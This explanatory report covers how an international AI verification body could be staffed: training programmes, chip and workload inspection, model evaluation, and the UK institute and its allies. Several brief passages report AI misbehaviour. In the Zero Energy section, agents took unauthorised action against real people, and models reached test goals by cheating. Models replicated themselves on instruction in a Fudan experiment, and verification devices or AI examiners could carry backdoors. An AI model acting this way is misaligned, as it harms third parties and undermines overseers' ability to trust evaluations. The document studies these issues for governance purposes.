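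Smaller training efforts have led to some new local institutions. Condor Camp trained 24 people in South Africa in November 2024. Participants later founded AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Eight applied for entry-level positions, including Anthropic's fellowship, and two got past the early stages.

The ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* sought funding for $12,000 stipends for recent African graduates, in line with those of other fellowships. The program says it has helped Africans join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations. These placements are a success for the graduates, but they add to expertise in Africa only if some of the graduates work there.

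A pan-African course in AI governance probably loses fewer people. Its 55 graduates came from governments, universities, companies and civil society, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*, and many presumably had careers to return to. They could help a government interpret a finding about a foreign model, but they would need technical colleagues to repeat the test.

### Buenos Aires and Bogotá

Argentina has the clearest record of where people went. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, founded in 2024, has helped at least five members, including its own directors, get full-time jobs, according to its *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*. Their employers include Apart Research, the technical company Equistamp and the British careers charity 80,000 Hours. The hub has also helped 20 members join training programmes run by others.

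None of those three employers is Argentine, but Apart's staff are spread across countries, and a person can work for it from Buenos Aires. Her skills then stay in the city, though the job doesn't make them available to any Argentine institution. The government could recruit her later, which would be harder if she had moved to London.

The hub's fellowship took six scholars in its first round in 2025 and has 15 places in its second. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) lists a $77,000 grant for scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires, where the scholars worked with local researchers. That arrangement develops local mentors, unlike Cape Town's reliance on supervisors abroad. The university also has a research group on AI safety.

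Low pay may undo some of this. BAISH advertises a stipend of $600 a month for 20 hours a week. In its funding appeal, it budgets $3,000 a month for a senior full-time post in Buenos Aires, less than an Anthropic fellow receives in a week. Argentina's lower living costs don't come close to making up the difference. Until the hub can fund such posts, it depends on 16 volunteers and a few part-time staff.

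The organiser of a weekend research contest in Bogotá faced the same limit. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes the contest, which Apart held at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region in 2026. The Bogotá site attracted 179 applicants and cost about $104 for each of the 33 people who came. Most participants had never done AI safety research. The site produced four of the 13 projects that Apart singled out. The organiser concluded that the site was limited only by the hours a volunteer with a full-time job could spare, not by talent or money.

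Participants need more than one good weekend to become evaluators, and those who want to continue have few local jobs to apply for. The contest's closing speaker, a Colombian alignment engineer, works for OpenAI. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* (2026) proposes sending an experienced organiser to a new city for three to six months and keeping them on as a mentor afterwards. That would help start a hub, but somebody would still have to pay the people who run it.

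### India and Singapore

India's two sites in the same contest, New Delhi and Bengaluru, submitted 35 of the 216 projects. Four of them ranked in the top fifth and none in the top tenth. These results suggest that India has more interest in AI safety than experience with it, though one weekend is weak evidence about a country with more than 50,000 AI researchers.

Stanford HAI counts about 110 AI researchers per 100,000 inhabitants in Singapore, compared with 65 in the United States. Singapore could therefore train safety specialists from a large existing workforce instead of starting with students. It is uncertain whether they would stay, since the country lost more researchers than it gained in 2025. The migration data for both countries cover the whole AI workforce and don't show where people go after safety training.

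### Who pays for the training

The same few funders provide much of the money for these programmes. Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported MATS, AI Safety South Africa and the Buenos Aires hub. A member of its staff argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that past spending of this kind had large and predictable effects on people who now work in the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both MATS and the Cape Town fellowship.

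A South African evaluator would satisfy a party that objects to inspectors with American or British passports. A party that objects to American methods or money would still object if she learned the work from a Google DeepMind researcher on a grant from California. A programme in which local researchers teach and a local employer pays would answer both objections, and the University of Buenos Aires has so far managed the teaching. The IAEA offers trainees from developing countries a possible route to an inspector's post, but AI safety graduates have no equivalent employer.

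## What staff an AI verification body would need

An AI verification body could fill most of its posts without hiring AI safety researchers. Its inspectors would spend much of their time counting chips, checking wiring and comparing records with electricity meter readings. AI safety expertise, which is scarce and found mainly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, would matter most for testing models.

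In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe two tasks for a verification body: confirming that the large-scale computing a country declares is what the country says it is, and looking for computing the country has not declared. They propose six layers of verification. Three use devices: security features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A fully developed version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a country trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

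The table sets out the main methods in this and the other leading proposals. The last column matters most to countries with few experts.

| Method | What it checks | Main skills | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Hardware, accounting | Any party that can send its own counters |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether equipment and wiring match the declared design | Hardware, networking, physical security | Parties with engineers on the visit |
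| Checking workloads | Whether the chips did the work their operator declared | Machine learning, cryptography, computer security | Parties that have examined the checking equipment |
| Evaluating models | What a model can do or tends to do | Evaluation, knowledge of the subject tested | Those with access to both the model and the tests |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of hidden sites or false records | Interviewing, AI research, protecting sources | Few people beyond those who hear the witness |
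| National technical means | Whether undeclared data centres exist | Analysis of images and signals | Anyone, for commercial satellite images; for secret intelligence, only the state that holds it |

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

The simplest verification method needs no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any.

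Inspectors can detect a small diversion without checking every chip. Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere. If the inspectors pick 3,000 serial numbers at random and look for each chip, they have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At two minutes per chip, the search takes 100 person-hours, which a team of five can finish in two and a half working days.

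*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. MIRI calculates that 100 H100s, an Nvidia chip that it uses as a unit of computing power, would take 117 days to reach that limit. Inspectors who visited every three months could therefore discover that 100 chips were missing before they reached it. But 1,000 H100s would need only 12 days, so the draft also requires continuous monitoring at every declared site.

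Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors could not physically examine millions of chips frequently. They would have inspectors check a data centre's hardware at the start, re-examine parts of it after repairs or a challenge from the other side, and make random visits. Repairs could take up a surprising amount of staff time because AI chips often develop faults, operators want to replace them quickly, and an unsupervised repair is a chance to install something forbidden.

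This kind of inspection is also the easiest for a host to accept from foreigners. An inspector using only her eyes and ears would learn the building's layout, inventory and connections, which she came to see, but would be very unlikely to learn anything about the models. If the host and the visiting country count the same racks, they can settle most disagreements by counting again.

### Checking what the chips did

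An accurate chip inventory doesn't show what the chips computed. To show that, an operator can commit to an exact version of its data while keeping the data secret for now. Equipment on the data centre's network turns the data passing through it into a short string of characters and sends the string to the other side. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the string, but changing even one character of the data would produce a different string.

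Later, the operator brings the original data to a second data centre, which both sides have inspected and which may be in a neutral country. Computers there check whether the data match the string. They can also rerun part of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.

The operator then has to show that its unexplained computing time is too short for a banned training run. How much it must explain depends on the treaty's limit. A data centre that runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days uses 900,000 chip-days. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a run of that size would take about 11,700 chip-days by MIRI's figures, so the operator would have to account for almost 99 per cent of the total. If the limit were 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 74 per cent would be enough. A stricter limit requires much more precise checking, and probably more people to do it.

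An AI verification body's staff would include cryptographers, network engineers and machine-learning engineers who know what a normal training run looks like. They would not need to know whether the resulting model was dangerous. Any party can ask for the training calculation to be repeated, but it must trust the computers that repeat it.

### Evaluating models

Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in testing another country's model: confirming that it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making sure the test works. Technology helps most with the first two, but it cannot fix a poor test. Some chips already have a protected mode that could run only code both sides had approved, without showing the model to the examiner or the test questions to the developer.

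The examiner has to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. This secrecy also makes the results hard for third countries to check. In MIRI's draft, the verification body's own officials run the tests, and other governments may receive only a summary. A government that doubts the summary can't repeat the tests, even if it employs excellent evaluators.

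Experts may disagree about the findings too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with older arms control, in which trained experts could validate physical measurements against objective standards. Without such standards for AI, each government would have to decide whose judgment to trust.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a verification body to interview. If two interviewers each spent a day on every employee, including preparation and notes, interviewing everyone once a year would take 10,000 person-days, or about 50 full-time interviewers. At least one interviewer in each pair should understand AI research well enough to recognise an evasive answer.

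The proposals differ on how much such interviews would achieve. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Harack and colleagues consider them weak when the stakes are high, because a government could keep witnesses away from the interviewers or staff a secret project with loyal people. Baker and colleagues think much depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. That suggests interviews would work better against a huge secret data centre, which needs builders, technicians and suppliers, than against a few researchers looking for a more efficient training method.

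National technical means would help find data centres. MIRI expects satellites to detect those with more than 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and electricity supply. Even commercial satellite images show large power lines, so a country without spy satellites could check some of these findings.

Secret intelligence might also show what the chips inside are computing, but a state that shares what it knows may reveal how it found out. If Washington told other governments that it had proof of a hidden Chinese training run but would not show it, whether they believed the claim would depend largely on their opinion of Washington.

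### What the proposals say about nationality

MIRI's draft is the most specific about which countries should supply the staff. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site inspectors representing the United States and China. The two countries would also interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. If a country demanded a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, it and the accused country would have to agree on the inspectors.

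These rules deal well with suspicion between the United States and China, because each has its own people taking part. They protect other countries less, because the verification body would have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments but not to Brazil or India. Agreement between the two rivals is good evidence when each would like to expose the other, but less so when they share an interest, such as keeping their lead over everyone else.

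Harack and colleagues suggest a different safeguard for disputes that automated checks cannot resolve. Human assessors would examine the secret material inside a neutral data centre and release only a verdict of compliant or not compliant. Because assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to agree not to work for any government or major AI company for several years afterwards. The safeguard would make assessors more trustworthy but harder to recruit, since it would rule out many of the best jobs in an AI evaluator's field.

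### How many inspectors?

A rough estimate of the number of staff is possible, although MIRI's draft gives no headcount and Harack and colleagues say only that their three kinds of inspection are feasible with "a reasonable number of inspectors".

If an agreement covered 200 data centres, and a team of five visited each one four times a year for three days each time, the visits would take 200 × 4 × 5 × 3, or 12,000 person-days a year. Four visits a year would fit MIRI's draft, under which countries update their chip registers at least every 90 days.

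The example also assumes that each inspector spends only 40 to 50 days a year in the field, because inspectors need time to travel, prepare, write reports, train and take leave. The body would then need 240 to 300 inspectors. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Person-days a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 240–300 |
| One visit a year | 3,000 | 60–75 |
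| Teams of three that stay two days | 4,800 | 96–120 |
| Monthly visits | 36,000 | 720–900 |
| 1,000 data centres | 60,000 | 1,200–1,500 |

The number of sites to inspect depends partly on the rules countries adopt. MIRI's draft would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But it would also let the verification body make countries move their chips into fewer buildings. Moving the chips from 1,000 sites to 200 would reduce the number of inspectors needed by about 1,000.

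Continuous presence would require more staff. MIRI cites American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident inspectors. Two at each of the 200 data centres would make 400 inspectors. Keeping two people at each site day and night would take about 2,000, because it takes roughly five employees to fill one post for all 8,760 hours of the year. Cameras and sensors could replace most of the night shifts if both sides trusted them.

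Challenge inspections would require few additional staff. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 a year in each country. If the United States and China each received the maximum, teams of five staying three days would spend 600 person-days on them, enough work for 12 to 15 inspectors. Finding inspectors whom both countries approve might be harder than funding them. If the body proposed 100 inspectors and the accused country rejected 90, the remaining ten would be enough for only two teams.

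### How many need AI expertise?

At the growth rate estimated in 2025, the world would have about 730 full-time technical AI safety researchers by late 2026, though that count leaves out many academics. If all 240 to 300 inspectors came from this group, the body would have to hire about a third to two-fifths of it.

Inspectors would not need to have worked on AI safety. A sensible team of five might have two hardware engineers, an accountant who reconciles chip registers with electricity and repair records, a computer security specialist, and a machine-learning engineer who reads logs and training code. Only the machine-learning engineer would need to understand AI models. At that ratio, a body with 300 inspectors would have 60 machine-learning engineers and 240 people with other skills.

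The number of evaluators depends on how many models the body tests. Suppose it tests 30 a year, and eight people spend six weeks on each. At 44 working weeks a year, that requires about 33 evaluators. If a second team with different nationalities has to repeat every test, the number rises to about 65.

| Work | Posts | AI expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, accounting and security inspection | 240 | None |
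| Reading logs and training code | 60 | Machine learning |
| Interviewing, technical half of each pair | 25 | AI research |
| Interviewing, other half | 25 | None |
| Evaluating models | 65 | AI safety |

Of these 415 posts, 265 (64 per cent) need no AI expertise, and only 65 (16 per cent) need AI safety researchers. The team sizes are invented. The table also leaves out managers, lawyers and translators, and including them would lower the share of AI specialists.

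Sixty-five evaluators would equal about two-thirds of the combined staff of the three specialist evaluation organisations in the 2025 staff count, which had about 100 full-time equivalents between them. Testing 100 models a year, with every test repeated, would take about 220 evaluators, more than twice that total. An agreement that limited only computation would need far fewer evaluators.

Hardware inspectors should be easier to find in many countries, since every large data centre already employs people who install and repair its equipment. The institution itself could take longer to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats an earlier estimate that AI institutions comparable to the nuclear ones may take "years or decades", and argues that AI is advancing too quickly to wait that long.

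### Could devices replace trusted experts?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an international body that would certify compliance through on-chip verification. Sensitive data would stay in the host country, which could ease governments' worries about sovereignty. The body would also audit contested results, so it would still need auditors whom both sides accepted, even if on-chip verification made it unimportant where inspectors came from in other cases.

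A device's designers could also build in a secret backdoor. Harack and colleagues therefore want rival countries to develop the equipment either together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or in public. Public development would let engineers anywhere look for flaws, and cash prizes would encourage them to try. This would particularly help countries that could spare a few engineers for a design review but couldn't staff an inspectorate.

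Even if a chip is well designed, the factory could make something different. Advanced chips are too complex for an outsider to inspect reliably after manufacture, and the companies that make them guard their methods closely. Governments would have to choose between sending experts into the factories, using older and slower chips that they can examine, and accepting the risk of a hidden flaw. Separate devices attached to ordinary AI chips are more promising because they can be simpler. Harack and colleagues suggest that a data centre could use three recording systems, one from each rival and one from a third country, and raise an alarm whenever their records differed. The third country would need engineers who could build its system.

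The verification body would also need staff to interpret alarms. Suppose each of the 200 data centres has 1,000 monitoring devices, and each device gives a false alarm once every ten years. The body would receive 20,000 false alarms a year, or about 55 a day. If resolving each one took half a day, it would need about 50 people just to handle false alarms. Governments would also have to trust these staff when they attributed an alarm at an American data centre to a broken sensor.

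Devices would therefore reduce the number of trusted experts the body needs, but it would still need some. It might employ a few dozen designers, examiners and analysts instead of a few hundred inspectors, and mistakes by the smaller group would affect every site at once. Their nationality could matter more than an ordinary inspector's unless the designs were public and several countries had checked the finished equipment.

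Most of the work still to be done on these devices is engineering. Baker and colleagues list 11 selected problems with the device-based layers, including the design of network taps, tamper-proof enclosures and methods for checking declared workloads. None is about deciding whether a model is dangerous, which they treat as a separate question from verification. A device might prove that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test, but experts would still have to decide whether the test measured the danger that worried governments.

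### Could AI run the evaluations?

AI evaluators would ease the shortage of human ones. A verification body could run as many copies as it could afford and, when they finished, delete all their records of what they had seen. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a "mutually trusted AI system" might examine a model and disclose only whether it complied, but they say this depends on favourable developments in AI technology.

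If an American company had trained the AI examiner, China could suspect it of overlooking faults in American models or of carrying hidden instructions. Americans would have the same worry about a Chinese examiner. Giving both governments a complete copy would let them confirm that they were running the same system, but they could not be sure from its files how it would behave. They would have to evaluate the examiner itself, which would still require the same scarce experts.

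The two countries could train an AI examiner together, but they would need a joint team of AI researchers and some agreement on what counts as dangerous. Each could instead use its own examiner. If both examiners reached the same conclusion, the two governments would have good reason to accept it, unless the systems had learned from similar data and missed the same things. If the examiners disagreed, the dispute would go back to human assessors.

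The examiner's origin also matters less when it finds a problem that others can reproduce. Suppose a Chinese system discovers a series of prompts that makes an American model break into a protected test network. American evaluators can enter the same prompts and see the result for themselves, so they don't have to trust the Chinese system. If that system reports that it found nothing, they have no result to reproduce. The model may be safe, or the examiner may have missed a problem because it was too weak, not thorough enough or biased in the model's favor.

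## Government AI institutes and their international network

A verification body looking for evaluators who don't work for AI companies could turn to government institutes. The best known is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023 to test advanced models and study how to make them safer. Nine countries and the European Union have formed a network to agree on how such tests should work.

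### Staff and money at the UK institute

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had grown to more than 100 technical staff, about double the 50 full-time equivalents in the 2025 staff count. Some of these staff study alignment or how chatbots influence people, so fewer are available to test for dangerous abilities.

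AISI receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public supercomputers. In October 2026 the UK government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Many of AISI's senior staff came from the companies whose models it tests. The chief scientist and the research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, whom the government made vice-chair in September, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, interim director until 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These backgrounds help AISI understand the models and the threats, but a suspicious foreign government could object to the staff's ties to American companies and British intelligence.

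Apart from senior leaders, AISI staff earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Trainees on Anthropic's fellowship receive slightly more than that on an annualized basis. Some AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers and describe their time in government as a "tour of duty".

Most people who finish a temporary post at an institute return to where they worked before, which may be an AI company. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his Anthropic shares after joining, but an institute can't easily make a young researcher give up the prospect of a future job at the company. The cooling-off period that Harack and colleagues propose for assessors would address this conflict of interest, if recruits accepted it.

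### What one test took

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test, is a cyber range, a simulated company network that an AI agent tries to take over. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted weakness for the agent to find.

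AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model took over the test network in all 12 runs. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so the test was probably somewhat easier than designed. Even so, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

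At those median prices, the 23 successful runs cost about $6,700. If five people worked on the range for five months at £100,000 a year each, their pay came to about £208,000, roughly 40 times the cost of the runs.

Money would not have been enough, because only OpenAI could provide the model before release and switch off its safeguards. The evaluator also needs a safe place to run the model. AISI disclosed that during another cyber test in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. By October, the institute was still working on the security of its test systems. A new institute would have to solve the same security problem with fewer engineers.

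### Why a cheap test can mislead

Each of Zero Energy's runs was cheap, but finding the limit of a model's ability can take many long runs. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. An agent allowed more tokens has more chances to plan, fail and try something else, but evaluators usually cap the number to save money.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how much that cap matters. Researchers estimated the longest hacking task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

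Suppose an agreement prohibited releasing any model that could reliably do eight hours of a skilled hacker's work. An institute that could test only with the smaller budget would clear the model, and one with the larger budget would object, even if both used the same tasks and made no mistakes.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern held, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

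With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of 78 tasks by five models would cost $39,000. If costs rose in proportion to the limit, the same tests with a limit of 1.25 billion tokens would cost nearly $1 million. AISI could pay that, but the US government's equivalent body, which The New York Times says will receive about $10 million this year, would have to spend almost a tenth of its budget.

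The disadvantage for poorer institutes varies by subject. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and it has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

France's institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to begin with light tests and look more closely if they find something, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That is sensible for most purposes, but a light hacking test can miss a model's ability to hack. One of AISI's older cyber ranges would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

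### Access depends on Washington

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers. In April 2026, these agreements made AISI the only government organisation outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos before a wider release. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

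Five months later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that it made the request "because they're American companies", and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that it was the second model the company had withheld in a month.

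Access was restored after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October, a month before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

This refusal of access between close allies did not result from a shortage or concentration of experts. AISI had plenty of skilled evaluators and a good record, but the developers were all in one country, whose government could ask them to stop cooperating. Training more evaluators in Nairobi or Seoul would not change that government's influence over access.

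Nationality can also affect access to models. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Taken literally, such a rule would allow access for the American who leads AISI's red team, which attacks models' safeguards, but not for their British colleagues.

Even when AISI has access to a model, it does not learn how the company trained it. Its evaluators can test whether the finished model can hack into a network, but they could not confirm that the developer had kept to a limit on training computation. An agreement with such a limit would still need the inspections and records described earlier.

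### Institutes in other countries

Other governments have organised their institutes very differently, so comparing headcounts is unreliable even where figures exist. A dash in the table marks a missing figure, not a zero.

| Body | Staff | Funding | Position and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical | £66 million a year | Government department; voluntary access to models |
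| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | — | About $10 million in 2026 | Government standards agency; guidelines and voluntary standards |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff | — | Can demand access to models and fine developers |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | — | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Government research programme |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | — | — | Part of an existing information technology agency |
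| Korean AI Safety Institute | — | — | Part of a state-funded research institute |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | — | — | Based at a university |
| France's INESIA | — | — | Partnership of existing public bodies |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | — | — | Central hub working with universities and other partners |
| Kenya | — | — | No dedicated institute when it joined the network in 2024 |

AISI's annual budget is about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's. But the September episode suggests that the American government has less need for a large institute to get access to models, since the leading developers are within its jurisdiction and it can call on other agencies to do the testing.

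The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers in the table. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to provide access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, and it can appoint outside experts to do the work. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern models offered in the EU, so they would be less useful for a model that a company kept for its own researchers. The office would also have to find the outside experts, and most of those with experience of frontier models are in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

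France's arrangement may be easier for a smaller country to copy. Pooling people from existing agencies avoids the cost of a new organisation and uses specialists in computer security and measurement. But those specialists still have other jobs, so an international body that borrowed them would compete with their own government for their time.

### The network of ten

The United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, though China has a counterpart body.

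At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits safety and describes the work as science, which might have made it easier for rivals to join.

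The American government describes its own role less neutrally. CAISI, which belongs to the US standards agency NIST, participates to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to distrust the network's standards, even if they were sound.

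AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement, most of them uncontroversial. For example, evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they begin, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should also estimate their uncertainty, check records of what the model did, and consider how it performs in different languages.

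The network's members left five questions open: which tests to prioritise, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, and how to test a whole AI system (the model plus the tools and software around it). The network completed its first guidance document when it met in Seoul in July 2026, and members published papers on three of the questions.

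In its paper on what to publish, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold sensitive material, such as test data on chemical weapons or cyberattacks, because publishing it could help an attacker. An agreement on dangerous abilities would rely on these tests, and governments outside the group that shares them still could not repeat them.

### Do different teams get the same result?

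The network's joint tests suggest that institutes often won't get the same results unless they agree on the details of the method beforehand. In the first test, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams examined Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to make up answers about a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method could affect the results.

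If a model solves a task in 30 per cent of attempts, a team that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 30 per cent, while a team that allows five and counts any success will record 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Either number could be right, depending on whether an attacker would get more than one try, but a treaty that set a limit of 50 per cent would have to specify how many attempts to count.

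Even if teams agreed on the number of attempts, their results could still differ. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, meaning that models reached the goal in ways the test's designers had not intended. One team might read the records and discount those successes, while another might simply count them.

The second joint test, in early 2025, covered ten languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. It needed people who could judge whether a translated question kept its meaning and whether an automated grader had interpreted the reply correctly. A large institute in London has no great advantage in this work, because a Kenyan evaluator could notice a mistranslated Kiswahili prompt that a better-paid British team would miss. The third joint test, in July 2025, examined leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks involving AI agents.

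Friendly governments ran these exercises, mainly to improve methods, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if one team's government wanted the model to pass and the other's wanted it to fail. The proficiency tests for chemical weapons laboratories are stricter, because an examiner knows the right answers in advance. Nobody knows the true hacking ability of a new model, so a joint AI test can show that two teams agree but not that they are right.

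The British and American institutes have also jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found in July 2026 that it was behind the leading American models at hacking. Its developer, Moonshot, publishes the weights of its leading models, so Chinese evaluators could run their own tests on Kimi K3. But they would need British or American help to repeat the tests of the American models with the safeguards off, or to use AISI's private tasks.

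### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations chooses experts differently. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the selection must also consider geographic and gender balance. The United States and China can therefore fill at most four seats, or 10 per cent, although together they contribute to at least 21 per cent of AI safety articles.

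The panel assesses existing research and reports on it every year without prescribing policy. It has no laboratory and no right to enter a data centre or examine an unreleased model. This makes wide representation much easier to achieve, because members need to be able to judge published evidence but do not need a team of engineers or a developer's cooperation. Geographic balance did not win the support of the United States, which has the most to inspect and voted against the panel's membership in February 2026.

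The panel could still be useful to an agreement. If governments disputed what a hacking score meant, its 40 scientists, who come from many countries, could say whether the method was sound and what the result left uncertain. They could not confirm to a government that AISI had obtained the score it reported unless AISI and the developer let somebody repeat the test.

### One strong institute or many?

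Concentrating evaluation in a few places has advantages. If ten institutes each spent five months building a network like Zero Energy, they would duplicate a lot of work. Developers would also have to share unreleased models with ten organisations, any of which might leak them. Britain's test of Mythos gave other governments a free early warning, and many of them then asked to learn from AISI, the technology secretary said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

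Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could be an honest broker, because it has the necessary talent and does not belong to either AI superpower. This argument is more convincing to Canada or Japan than to China, because Britain is an American ally, much of AISI's senior staff came from American companies, and the institute lost access as soon as the US government asked for a pause.

Governments that rely on AISI also see only part of its work, because it keeps much of its research private and shares it with selected agencies and companies. A Kenyan finance minister who wanted to know whether a new model threatened the country's banks might have to act on a summary, with no way to tell whether the withheld results were more alarming.

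AISI has made some of its work easier to check by publishing Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so anyone can look for faults in the code. Several other national institutes also use Inspect, which saves them money. If they all rely on it, though, an unnoticed fault could produce the same wrong answer in every country.

Other governments could check AISI's most important findings without building institutes of the same size. Most of the cost of the Zero Energy range was in building it, while a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If AISI lent the range to a small team from Kenya or Brazil, that team could repeat the test a dozen times for about $2,000. It would need a secure place to work and a few people who could set up the runs and recognise cheating. It would also need the model with its safeguards off, which AISI has no authority to lend.

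## China's AI safety researchers and US–China verification

China may have enough AI safety researchers to check American developers itself, even if Britain's AI Security Institute never persuades Beijing that an American model is safe. If so, the concentration of experts might do little harm to a US–China agreement. Each country would send its own evaluators to check the other's developers, and only third countries would have to take the results on trust. Whether this would work depends on how skilled China's evaluators are and how much each government would let the other's evaluators see.

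### Who does the work in China

Universities, state-backed laboratories and companies in China all do AI safety research. In 2023, for example, a Peking University team published a new version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. People can prefer a detailed answer to a dangerous question because it is helpful. The Peking team had people judge helpfulness and harm separately, and trained a scoring model on each set of judgments. Training then rewarded the chatbot for helpfulness and applied a growing penalty if its answers exceeded a limit on harm.

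Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In December 2024 they reported that two models anyone could download had made running copies of themselves, Meta's in 50 per cent of attempts and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. The researchers had given the models tools for operating a computer and told them to replicate, so the experiment tested their ability to replicate but not whether they would do so unprompted.

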